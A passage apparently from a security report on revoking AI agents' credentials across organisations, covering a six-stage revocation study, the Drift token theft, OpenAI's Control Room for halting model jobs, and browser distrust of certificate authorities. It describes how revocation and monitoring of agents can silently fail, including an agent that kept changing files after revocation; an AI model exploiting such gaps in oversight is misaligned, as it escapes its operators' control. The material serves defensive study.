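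The distributor may have several ordering servers, and each may have a stored record that the agent had permission. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path of a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. In the paper, a "gateway" is a program that sits between agents and a tool and controls which calls reach the tool.

| Stage | General meaning | For the purchasing agent |
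|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer records the revocation | The hospital group's server marks the authority as withdrawn |
| C1 | The sender saves a notice for delivery | The server puts a signed notice in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver acknowledges delivery | The distributor's computer replies that the notice has arrived |
| C3 | The receiver verifies and stores the notice | That computer checks the signature and saves the notice |
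| C4 | Every gateway enforces it | Each ordering server blocks the agent and confirms that it has done so |
| C5 | No forbidden action takes effect | No order from the agent goes through during an agreed period |

Many systems can report success at C2 or C3. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has confirmed it, and separate records show that none of the forbidden actions took effect.

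Checking cannot safely stop at C3, because two cases can have identical records up to that point and different outcomes. In both, the distributor has received and stored the same notice. In the first, all its ordering servers block the agent. In the second, an internal connection fails and one server lets an order through. Any test that uses only the records up to C3 must give the same result for both cases. A result of "complete" would be wrong for the second case, and a result of "not complete" would mean the test could never confirm a revocation that worked.

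Even a complete revocation covers only the gateways on the list, the calls that somebody checked, and the agreed period. If the distributor has forgotten about an old ordering server, nobody will request confirmation from it.

### Sixteen computers and one blocked connection

Liu and colleagues tested how much could go wrong between C3 and C4. They rented 16 computers in one region of Amazon's cloud service. Eight were gateways, and the other eight ran an identity server called Keycloak, its database, two receivers for revocation notices, a file service, a database service, a program that sent the agents' calls, and a program that caused the fault.

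Each receiver was responsible for four gateways. A test ran like this:

1. Keycloak opened a session and then ended it, which sent a signed revocation notice to both receivers.
2. The receivers saved the notice and were supposed to pass it on to their gateways.
3. The test program sent 225 calls through the eight gateways. Each would create a file or a database entry if a gateway allowed it.
4. The researchers counted the new files and entries directly instead of relying on the gateways' own reports.

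A firewall rule, added to cause the fault, blocked the path from the second receiver to its four gateways and left everything else working. The second receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation notice, so Keycloak received no sign that the revocation had failed.

| Condition | Calls that took effect, out of 225 |
|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 0 |
| Second receiver cut off from its gateways | 112 |
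| Connection restored | 0 |

The 112 calls were all those assigned to the four gateways that had not received notice of the revocation. Liu and colleagues repeated the test 30 times, then set up another 16 computers and ran it 30 more times. The numbers were the same every time.

The experiment shows that a revocation can look successful to the sender while half the receiver's gateways do not apply it. The percentage, just under 50%, follows from the design. If the fault had cut off one gateway instead of four, about 28 calls would have taken effect. The experiment therefore does not estimate how often revocations fail in real companies, and its 60 identical results are not independent evidence about them.

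Offering both push and polling does not automatically solve this. In a related test, a receiver that polled for its notices passed them on successfully. But once a receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, the sender stops holding it for collection, so the receiver cannot poll for it later. The sender needs to keep the notice open until the gateways confirm that they have acted on it.

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks for all six stages. They compared it with simpler rules in eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly reported completion in the other seven. A rule that waited for every gateway's confirmation was still wrong in five cases, for example when a call had taken effect before a confirmation arrived. The full monitor made no mistakes, but the researchers had designed the cases to test it, so the comparison mainly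 illustrates the kinds of error to expect.

### A live agent that keeps working

The main experiment used calls fixed in advance, but a real agent might stop after one refusal or try another tool. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an existing agent from the MCPMark benchmark, running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model. The agent worked on ten tasks involving files and databases, twice under each condition.

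The researchers let the agent finish its first tool call. Before it received the result, they revoked its session and waited until both receivers had confirmed the notice. Then they let it continue.

| After the revocation | Gateways informed | Gateways not informed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made more calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
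| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them (31 rather than 344), presumably because it gave up soon after its tools stopped working. The difference therefore does not mean that revocation prevented 313 harmful calls. It is more useful to compare the number of changes the agent made, which was 145 without the refusals and zero with them.

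This test was limited to one model on one computer, and the agent passed only 4 of its 60 task runs. A more capable agent might have made fewer wasted calls and more changes. The main experiment used only one version of Keycloak, whose notice feature was still experimental, and gateway software that the researchers wrote themselves. They got the same result with a different policy program, OPA, but again on a single computer.

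### Checking more often or sending more notices

Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways to distribute revocations to 1,000 gateways, with an uncooperative operator withholding notices from 20% of them. To pass, a method had to get an explicit revocation to every gateway, leave evidence that it had done so, avoid blocking legitimate calls, and stay within limits on network traffic. The table shows six of the ten.

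| Method | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credential expires after 60 seconds | Failed | Nobody sends a revocation or records that it took effect |
| Ask about every call, and allow it if there is no answer | Failed | 600 messages per gateway, and no record of enforcement |
| Ask about every call, and refuse it if there is no answer | Failed | It also blocked 20% of legitimate activity |
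| Send each gateway a signed notice | Failed | 20% of gateways never got it |
| Gateways read a signed log every 10 seconds | Passed | About 51 revoked calls per gateway got through first |
| Send notices, and let gateways get missing ones from each other | Passed | Fewer than one revoked call per gateway got through |

When a certificate authority's server failed to answer, browser makers had to choose whether to accept the certificate or reject it. The distributor faces the same choice when the hospital group's server is down. If it allows orders, someone who has stolen an agent's credentials has a reason to knock that server offline. If it refuses them, a technical fault could leave a hospital without catheters.

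The test is too strict about expiry for many agents. A 60-second credential fails because the test requires an explicit notice and evidence, but the credential does stop working. A vendor that can tolerate a minute's exposure might reasonably prefer it to a system of notices that somebody has to maintain. Its main weakness is that it doesn't give the hospital group proof of exactly when the distributor stopped accepting orders.

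The method in the last row also failed when the operator blocked half the gateways, because it used 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 that Liu and colleagues had set in advance. It still let through fewer than two revoked calls per gateway, and a distributor with eight ordering servers would hardly notice the extra messages. The simulation used simplified models of each method, so none of these figures describes the performance of a real product.

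### The theft of Drift's tokens

Revocation across companies had a serious test in August 2025. Salesloft, a sales software company, owned Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites. These businesses had given Drift OAuth tokens so it could use their other systems, particularly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Google did not say how many of them had lost data.

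| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known theft of data from Salesforce |
| 9 August | The attackers use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | They copy Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
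| 26 August | Google publishes a warning about the thefts from Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google warns that all tokens connected to Drift may be compromised |

According to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers presented genuine tokens, which Salesforce accepted, and did not exploit a weakness in Salesforce itself.

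Salesloft acted on 20 August, the day it announced that it had detected a problem, but the thefts had begun twelve days earlier. The attackers had already copied the support cases of one victim, Cloudflare, three days before Salesloft acted (Cloudflare, 2025). Faster revocation after 20 August would not have protected those cases, but earlier detection might have, since the attackers first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring before they copied the data.

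A single five-minute access token stolen at a random moment would have had about a one in three chance of lasting long enough for the 202-second export. But the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Anyone with a working refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, however quickly each one expires, so short-lived access tokens alone would have given limited protection. Binding the refresh token to a private key in secure hardware would prevent this renewal, provided the attackers could not also use the hardware.

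The first revocation also missed some of the stolen tokens. Drift could connect to hundreds of services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Salesloft at first said that customers who did not use Salesforce were unaffected. Google then found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and revoked them. Businesses that had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke the keys at each outside service themselves, because Salesloft could not.

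In its 20 August notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that tokens had been stolen, Krebs on Security reported. Some customers may not have understood the urgency, and a busy administrator could easily have put off reconnecting until the following week.

Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted passwords and keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had used them. It told the affected customers on 2 September, by which time the attackers had held any other secrets in their support requests for 16 days.

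A September 2026 proposal for an "Open Revocable Key Standard" would speed up revocation once a leak is found. In *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, Honea (2026) argues that every leaked credential should be revoked, or in the process of being revoked, within sixty seconds of being found. This would be a large improvement for keys like the 104 that Cloudflare found, but the sixty seconds start only when somebody finds the leak.

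### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

Revocation is much easier when one company controls everything. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system for the company's research computers that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a single job. Monitoring software watches what models are doing and can send Control Room the number of a suspicious job. Each time a job requests output from a model, it must pass through a single checkpoint, where the system rejects the request if the job no longer has permission.

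The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary copy of earlier permissions that the system uses so it doesn't have to check each one again. The gateways in Liu and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness, but OpenAI knows where all its caches are and how long they last, and is trying to eliminate the delay.

Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it. OpenAI can accept this policy in research because a breakdown there delays experiments. The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models but not the services the company sells to the public, which have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

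OpenAI's 35 seconds and Drift's twelve days are not directly comparable, because the 35 seconds are counted from a decision and the twelve days from a theft. Counted from the decision, Salesloft and Salesforce also acted quickly, on the same day. A better comparison is how completely access could be revoked. OpenAI can stop a job everywhere with one instruction, while Google was still finding Drift tokens that nobody had cancelled eight days after the first revocation. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that as agents deal with more outsiders, the controls over them move further out of the deploying organisation's reach.

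The vendor could build a small version of Control Room that requires each copy it hosts to get permission before every model call, and blocks the call if the permission service is down. This would stop a hijacked agent quickly, but it would not stop the thief in the opening example, who uses the stolen key on a different computer and never needs the vendor's model.

To stop that thief, the vendor needs the distributor's help. The vendor should keep a list of every company that accepts its agents' credentials, with a contact who can act at night, and ask each company to confirm that all its ordering servers have blocked the run. Salesloft's customers would have benefited from a similar list of every service they had connected to Drift. The companies could practise monthly by revoking a test agent and trying to place an order with it through each server.

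The distributor has one advantage over Cloudflare, because goods leave a warehouse more slowly than data leaves a database. If the thief orders 4,000 catheters at 9:20 and the lorry departs at 4 p.m., a revocation that takes an hour still arrives in time. The distributor should check an agent's credentials and authority again just before dispatch, and cancel any order from a run that the vendor has revoked since the order was placed. For large orders, it can also query the hospital group's server directly, and phone the purchasing department if the server doesn't respond. Once an agent has read the hospital group's contract prices, however, a later check cannot undo the disclosure, so tokens that give access to data should have the shortest lifetimes.

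## Withdrawing trust from an issuer

The vendor can revoke one copy's stolen credential, but this does not help if the issuer is the problem. A certificate authority (CA) that has lost control of its signing key, or keeps vouching for the wrong people, can produce new false certificates as fast as anyone revokes the old ones. The remedy is distrust, which means software stops accepting the CA's certificates.

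On the web, root programs make this decision. These are the teams at browser and operating system makers that choose which CAs their software trusts. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft run the main ones. A CA that loses their approval can still sign certificates, but few website owners would pay for a certificate that produces a warning in most browsers.

### Three ways to stop trusting a CA

| Method | Effect on websites | When it fits |
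|---|---|---|
| Block particular keys at once | Every site that depends on those keys fails the same day | Somebody has stolen or guessed a key |
| Refuse certificates logged after a set date | Existing certificates work until they expire, and new ones fail | The CA has become unreliable, but its existing certificates seem sound |
| Remove the root | Every certificate that leads only to that root fails | The risk is serious, or few customers remain |

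Suppose a CA has 100,000 certificates in use, each valid for 200 days, and issued them at a steady rate. If browsers remove its root today, 100,000 websites break immediately. If browsers keep accepting the existing certificates and refuse only new ones, about 500 certificates expire each day, and their owners switch to another CA when they needed a new certificate anyway. After 200 days, all the certificates have expired. Once the maximum lifetime falls to 47 days in 2029, this process will take no more than 47 days.

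The dated method does not protect against false certificates that the CA issued before the cut-off. It therefore suits a CA whose future conduct is in doubt better than one whose key has been stolen.

### A date the CA cannot change

The CA sets the start date on every certificate it issues. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had backdated certificates to get around the ban on SHA-1. When Mozilla then refused WoSign's new certificates, it still had to rely on the start date to identify them, so it threatened to remove WoSign's roots completely if it caught any more backdating.

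Chrome now uses the timestamps that Certificate Transparency (CT) logs sign when a CA submits a certificate. The rule is simple:

```
earliest log timestamp on or before the cut-off  →  treat as usual
earliest log timestamp after the cut-off         →  refuse
```

If a CA issues a certificate in December and writes October as the start date, the logs' timestamps will still be from December. The CA would need a log operator to issue a false timestamp. One could be enough, because Chrome uses the earliest timestamp, but it would also commit the operator to publishing the entry by a deadline in October. Anyone who had copied the log at the time could show that the entry was missing.

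Software that doesn't check these timestamps cannot apply the rule. It has to accept all of a CA's certificates or none of them.

### Symantec's test certificates and partners

Symantec, an American security company, owned several of the web's best-known CAs. In September 2015 one of them, Thawte, issued a certificate for `google.com` that Google had not requested. Google found it in the CT logs. Symantec said employees had issued the certificate while testing its systems, and it dismissed those employees.

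Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates, which named Google, the browser maker Opera and three other organisations. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google then told Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016 onwards. At the time, Chrome required logging only for extended validation certificates.

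In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, a researcher who monitors the logs, reported more suspicious certificates. These came through CrossCert, a Korean company. Symantec had let CrossCert and three other partners check applicants themselves and obtain certificates in Symantec's name.

Symantec and Google disagreed about how many certificates were affected. Symantec counted only those it had identified as wrong. Google counted far more because it considered the partners' work as a whole unreliable, and it accused Symantec of failing to supervise them or to disclose their failures promptly. Symantec's method is the better measure of harm, and Symantec said that no consumer had been harmed. But a root program has to decide whether to accept future certificates, so a partner with poor records is a problem even if most of its certificates are correct.

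According to Google, Symantec's CAs had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in January 2015, though the share had since fallen. Removing them immediately would have broken a substantial part of the web.

In March 2017 Google proposed to gradually reduce the maximum lifetime it would accept for Symantec's certificates to nine months. It also proposed to stop showing company names from Symantec's extended validation certificates for at least a year. Symantec called the proposal irresponsible and said that Google had singled it out. Mozilla published a list of complaints and invited Symantec to answer each one. After months of public argument, Google settled on a different plan, under which another CA would issue Symantec's certificates while Symantec rebuilt its systems.

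| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | Google settles the final plan |
| August 2017 | Symantec agrees to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a share in DigiCert |
| December 2017 | DigiCert takes over issuing |
| April 2018 | Chrome 66 refuses Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 refuses the rest of the old system's certificates |
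| December 2018 | Firefox 64 does the same |

Chrome refused the oldest certificates first. Symantec had not had to log most of those, so outsiders had no way to examine them.

Mozilla had also planned to finish in October. But that month, more than a year after the plan became public, well over 10,000 of the million most popular websites were still using the affected certificates, and Mozilla decided to wait for the next version of Firefox. The websites' owners had done nothing wrong, and some may not have known which company was behind the brand name on their certificate.

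### Shorter notice and broader grounds

Google took much less time over later cases, as this table of Chrome's decisions shows.

| CA | Announcement | Cut-off | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | July 2017 | April and October 2018 | About 9 and 15 months |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | 137 days |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 62 days |
| eMudhra's remaining root | Early November 2026 | 16 November 2026 | Less than two weeks |

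The figures aren't strictly comparable. Symantec's customers had to replace certificates that were still valid, while in the other three cases the cut-off applied only to new ones. A website owner whose Entrust certificate ran until spring 2025 could ignore the announcement until then. Shorter notice was therefore much less disruptive for customers, though it was harder on the CAs, which lost their main source of new business within weeks.

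Google's grounds for withdrawing trust also changed. Symantec and its partners had issued certificates that they should not have. Entrust's best-known failure in 2024 concerned thousands of extended validation certificates that lacked a required web link. Nobody could have used this omission to impersonate a bank, but Entrust was reluctant to revoke the certificates on time. Google cited a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. It gave similar reasons for acting against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

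Google's approach gives a CA a reason to take small rules seriously before it makes a dangerous mistake. A CA that can't replace certificates on time when the fault is harmless probably couldn't do it after a break-in either. But the phrase "a pattern" gives the root program a lot of discretion. It could treat two CAs with similar records differently, and neither CA could know in advance how many incidents would be too many.

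Entrust first arranged to sell certificates from another CA, SSL.com, and then sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in January 2025.

### Eight keys that anyone could work out

In October 2026 the root programs faced a more urgent case. The Indian company eMudhra had created eight intermediate CA keys with almost no randomness. In *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, Greig (2026) reports that one private key was the number 4 and two others were 56 and 115.

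These keys used elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics in which the owner chooses a secret number and combines it with a fixed starting point, G:

`public key = private number × G`

Anyone can calculate the public key from the private number. Finding the private number from the public key is infeasible if the number is random and 384 bits long, because there are about 4 × 10^115 possibilities. eMudhra's private numbers lay between 4 and 237. An attacker could calculate 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until a result matched the public key in eMudhra's certificate, which would take a computer less than a second.

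A researcher called Wayne found the keys. To prove it without publishing them, Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with all eight keys and sent the signatures to the root programs, according to the disclosure site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | eMudhra creates the keys |
| 17 October 2026 | Wayne reports them, and Chrome and Firefox block them the same day |
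| 19 October | Apple blocks them, and maintainers of other trust lists receive a warning |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them, and the problem becomes public |
| 22 October | eMudhra announces that it will leave the business |
| 16 November | Chrome's cut-off for new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root |

Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome's block took effect without an update or a restart because it used the lists that Chrome already receives in the background. Google blocked the keys themselves rather than only listing the certificates. This mattered because another CA, Sectigo, had also signed certificates for eMudhra's intermediates, so a browser that removed only eMudhra's roots could still have followed a chain from the same weak keys up to a Sectigo root.

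eMudhra said that it revoked the intermediates within 14 hours. It traced the fault to one step in the procedure for creating the keys. Two independent audits had missed it, although checking whether a public key corresponds to a very small number takes a fraction of a second. An auditor who confirms that staff followed a procedure will not necessarily notice that the procedure is wrong.

### Chrome's decision on the second root

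Chrome removed one of eMudhra's two roots soon after the report. It left the other in place while root programs and members of the public questioned eMudhra about how it creates and stores keys. In early November, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced a cut-off date for the second root, because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight known keys.

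Nobody had shown that the second root was unsafe, so this put the burden of proof on the CA. That seems fair, since only eMudhra knew how it had made its other keys. Browsers would have had to wait for an attack to get evidence of their own. The timestamps let Google act on its suspicion without breaking existing sites. Certificates are limited to 200 days, so the last one issued before the cut-off will expire around 4 June 2027.

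Google reserved the option to bring the removal forward if it learned of further risks, and it let companies override the cut-off by explicitly trusting the root on their own computers. An override helps a company whose internal systems depend on eMudhra but leaves that company exposed.

The faster measures inconvenienced some users, who reported that two Indian government websites would not load securely. Mozilla's public record of the incident, *eMudhra*, lists both reports as duplicates of the case.

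eMudhra (2026) described its withdrawal from the global business as voluntary. Certificates for websites brought in only 1% of the company's revenue, Greig reports, and its chairman blamed the cost of compliance and "social media amplification". iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* later reported the revocation of eight more CAs and Microsoft's decision to withdraw its trust.

### Software outside the browser

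Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari users were probably safe even before 17 October, because these browsers enforce Certificate Transparency and the logs contained no certificates from the eight intermediates.

Many other programs don't enforce CT and would have accepted a forged certificate for 18 months. Nobody knows whether attackers took advantage of this. Many of these programs also ignore revocation, so eMudhra's own revocation did not protect them and they needed a software update.

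*Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) had already described why these programs fall behind. It compared the lists of trusted roots in browsers, operating systems and programming tools. Nearly all came from Apple's, Microsoft's or Mozilla's list. Linux distributions, Android and the programming platform Node.js started from Mozilla's, but their maintainers often updated late or made careless changes of their own. So when Mozilla removed a CA, software that used a copy of its list could keep trusting it until somebody updated the copy.

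Copies can also lose information. Mozilla can restrict a root by date, but many programs use a plain file that lists only the roots. The people who maintain such a file must either remove a CA too early or leave it in too long. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, removed Symantec's roots in June 2020 and had to restore them the same month because the removal broke connections that Mozilla's software still allowed.

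Maintainers reacted faster to eMudhra than this history suggests. The main Python package of trusted roots was updated on 19 October, and fixes followed for Debian, Ubuntu, Go, Node.js and others. The disclosure site still listed fixes for FreeBSD and the JavaScript tool Bun as pending. But a fix protects a computer only once somebody installs it. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that dozens of products have built-in trust lists and that most organisations have no inventory of them. The weak intermediates do not expire until April 2040.

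Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) tracked attempted attacks and the progress of these updates. Antipov (2026), in *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports the results. Over about a week from 21 October, Cloudflare recorded some 22,000 attempted connections that involved certificates from the weak keys:

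- About two-thirds went to test sites that people had set up to check their own software.
- Nearly all the rest went to servers whose owners had apparently made the certificates themselves.
- About 160 involved certificates with other people's domain names, including names connected with internet-linked devices.

One forged certificate was dated less than an hour after the public disclosure, but the forger could have chosen any date. Cloudflare saw no sign that anyone had intercepted traffic. But its measurements began four days after Wayne's report, so they cannot show whether this happened in the previous 18 months, and a careful attack on a few targets would be hard to detect.

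Cloudflare also ran about 50 million checks to find out which software still accepted the weak keys. Up-to-date browsers mostly refused them. Among apps that display web pages using WebView, a component built into Android, about 30% to 40% accepted them. In traffic from large networks, the software accepted the keys in more than half of the checks, but that traffic came largely from bots, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary users.

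### Agents that connect through unprotected software

AI agents probably resemble those bots more than they resemble people with browsers, though this is an inference because Antipov gives no separate figure for agents. Agents commonly contact services through programs written in Python, JavaScript or Go, and these programs use whatever trust list came with the language or the operating system. But an agent that operates a current version of Chrome would get Chrome's protection.

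Suppose the purchasing agent runs from a software package that the vendor built in September 2026. An attacker who controls part of the network redirects the agent's connection and presents a forged certificate for `orders.distributor.example`. The agent accepts the certificate and sends the order, its access token and the hospital group's contract prices. If the token is tied to the agent's key, the attacker can't use it to place orders. But the attacker now has the prices and can return a false confirmation, so the hospital would wait for catheters that won't arrive.

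The distributor's checks can't help here, because the distributor never receives the order. The vendor has to protect its own side of the connection. The disclosure site offered a useful test by running pages with certificates from the weak intermediates. A safe program would refuse to connect to these pages. The vendor should run such a test from inside each package its agents use, because a test in an employee's browser would only show whether the browser is safe.

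A vendor should also know in advance where its trust lists are. Cloudflare used AI to search its source code and found its remaining vulnerable components within four hours, but it took up to 11 days, from 19 to 30 October, to finish the high-priority repairs. A small vendor with agents on customers' own servers could easily take longer.

### Who could remove an issuer of agent credentials

The distributor also relies on issuers to vouch for agents, and an issuer could create guessable keys, as eMudhra did. Each distributor would then have to learn of the problem, assess it and change its own settings. No organisation handles such problems for agents on behalf of many distributors, as the root programs do for websites. Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

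Four kinds of organisation could plausibly take on the job:

| Candidate | Power to enforce | Conflict of interest | Recourse for a removed issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large platforms | Strong wherever agents use their software or marketplaces | They may issue credentials themselves | An internal appeal, then the courts |
| Payment networks | Strong for purchases, none for agents that only read data | They earn fees on each transaction | Dispute procedures in their contracts |
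| Governments | The force of law, within their borders | They may protect domestic companies | The courts |
| A standards body | Weak unless others follow its decisions | Issuers may be voting members | A formal but slow appeal |

**Large platforms** are most like today's root programs. A company whose software carries a large share of agent traffic could affect thousands of relying parties overnight by changing a default setting. It might also sell its own agents and credentials, which would give it a conflict of interest. The web already has this conflict, since Google runs both Chrome and a CA. Publishing the evidence against each CA has helped to contain it, and so have the three other major root programs, which can reach a different conclusion. An agent platform that had no rivals or decided in private would lack at least one of these restraints.

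Payment networks can refuse a transaction before any money moves, and they already have contracts with the buyer's and seller's banks. They would suit the purchasing agent well if the hospital group pays through such a network, but many hospitals pay on invoice instead. A network would also have little reason to act against an agent that reads confidential prices without buying anything.

Governments can compel companies that would ignore anyone else, but a ministry that wants a national champion may be slow to remove one. India's technology ministry accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering" about eMudhra while it was still investigating the company. Meanwhile, CERT-In, the country's computer emergency team, warned that attackers could use the keys to impersonate websites and steal passwords. A government can also be a customer of the issuer it has to judge, as the Dutch government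 was when it made a defensible request that Microsoft delay its block on DigiNotar.

**A standards body** has the fewest commercial reasons to favour one issuer if it limits issuers' voting power. The CA/Browser Forum, the nearest example on the web, cannot remove a CA, and each root program decides that for itself.

The web's division of labour seems worth copying. A standards body could write the rules and publish incident reports, while several platforms, payment networks or groups of large buyers each decide which issuers to accept. They would sometimes disagree, so an agent might be able to order from only some distributors. That would be inconvenient, but it would limit the damage from any one biased or mistaken decision. For medical supplies, hospital groups and distributors could begin with a shared list of accepted issuers that their order systems download every hour.

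An issuer also needs a fair hearing, but a stolen key must be blocked before a hearing could finish. The eMudhra case suggests two steps. The enforcer would block a compromised key at once on technical proof, such as Wayne's signatures, and hear objections afterwards. It would then send the issuer written questions and publish the answers before deciding about the rest of the issuer's business. An issuer that loses should be able to apply again with new keys, as Mozilla allowed WoSign to do.

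### Keeping every issuer small enough to remove

The threat of removal is weaker against a large issuer. Removing Symantec took 21 months, from Ayer's report to Chrome 70, and Google gave Symantec's size as its main reason for moving gradually. Removal can also make the next problem bigger, because the removed issuer's customers move to other issuers. Symantec's business went to DigiCert and Entrust's to Sectigo, both already large CAs.

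A limit on each issuer's market share would address this directly, but somebody would have to enforce it, and it could punish an issuer for being good. It may be easier to make sure that agents can switch. The share of all agents that would stop when an issuer disappears depends on both its size and its customers' preparations:

`share stopped = issuer's share × (1 − share of its agents with a working backup)`

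| Issuer's share of agents | Its agents with a backup | All agents stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 36% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 40% | 90% | 4% |

An issuer with 40% of the market whose customers have backup credentials would be easier to remove than one with 10% whose customers have none. So a buyers' group could require every vendor that handles large orders to hold credentials from a second issuer.

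The backup issuer has to be independent of the main one. eMudhra's weak intermediates had certificates from both eMudhra and Sectigo, which looked like two separate sources of trust, but both sets of certificates were for the same guessable keys. Two issuers that belong to one parent company or run the same key-generation software could also fail together. A backup tends to stop working if nobody uses it, so the distributor could refuse a vendor's main issuer for one hour each quarter and check whether test orders still arrive.

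Removal does little to deter an issuer that earns almost nothing from credentials. Website certificates were 1% of eMudhra's revenue, so it could leave the market within five days of the report. A cloud company that gives agent credentials away with its other services might be just as willing to stop issuing them, and its customers would bear most of the burden. The contract should require such an issuer to keep its revocation service running and help customers move, as eMudhra promised.

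### A cut-off date for credentials that last minutes

The dated method would need changes before it worked for agents. A website keeps working after the cutoff date because its existing certificate is valid for weeks or months more. If the purchasing agent's credentials last 15 minutes and the distributor refuses any issued from midnight on, every copy of the agent will have stopped by 12:15 a.m., almost as abruptly as if the root had been removed.

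The date should therefore apply to the longer-lasting key with which the vendor vouches for its running copies, provided that a public log records that key. The distributor could then use this rule:

```
vendor's key logged on or before the cut-off  →  accept its agents for 30 more days
vendor's key logged after the cut-off         →  refuse its agents
```

The vendor's agents could keep renewing their 15-minute credentials during those 30 days, while the vendor found another issuer to vouch for it. The discredited issuer could not introduce a new false vendor, because the log would date that entry after the cut-off. A false entry logged before the cut-off would still be accepted, so vendors would need to search the log for their own names as soon as they heard of the problem.

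This doesn't work if the issuer signs each running copy's credential itself, as Sharif's draft proposes for sub-agents. The distributor would then have to either keep accepting new signatures from an issuer it no longer trusts or cut off every agent within minutes.

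## Changing keys and algorithms without losing the identity

If the distributor stops trusting the vendor's issuer, the vendor can keep its key and ask another issuer to certify it. But if the algorithm has a weakness, every key that uses it is at risk, however carefully its owner made and guarded it. The vendor then needs new keys, and the distributor has to be able to tell that the agent using them is the same one it has dealt with for years.

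Website owners now face a change like this, which Chrome's security team announced on 3 December 2026 in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

### Chrome's deadline for P-256

From 15 March 2027, Chrome intends to reject any website certificate whose chain contains a CA key on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, and show visitors a full-page warning. eMudhra's guessable keys also used an elliptic curve, but the new rule applies even to keys that nobody could guess.

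| Key | Chrome's rule |
|---|---|
| A publicly trusted CA's root or intermediate | Applies, whenever the CA created it |
| The website's own key | Does not apply, though Google urges owners to replace P-256 keys |
| A private CA that an organisation has added to its own copies of Chrome | Does not apply |

The exemption for websites' own keys is large. A little more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to figures in AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). But a thief with a website's key can impersonate only that website, which is less dangerous than having a CA's key and being able to sign a certificate for any site.

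Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, checked the keys of the CA certificates that Chrome trusts to find out how many CAs the rule affects. Hurst found 340 certificates with P-256 keys, held by eight of the 43 CA owners in Chrome's program. About 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on these 340, while Google's own estimate is about 25%.

| CA owner | Share of unexpired certificates affected | Intermediates on P-256 | Intermediates on larger curves |
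|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 15.2% | 9 | 0 |
| Sectigo | 5.8% | 248 | 30 |
| SSL.com | 2.0% | 4 | 48 |
| Microsec | Under 0.1% | 30 | 1 |
| Amazon Trust Services | Under 0.1% | 27 | 35 |
| DigiCert | Under 0.1% | 11 | 53 |
| OISTE | Under 0.1% | 5 | 1 |
| iTrusChina | Under 0.1% | 3 | 0 |

Google's browser has therefore put most of the work on Google's own CA. Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, says it chose P-256 because the signatures are small and quick to check. The larger P-384 seemed to offer no extra protection, because experts expected a quantum computer to break both curves together.

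### Why fifteen weeks may be enough

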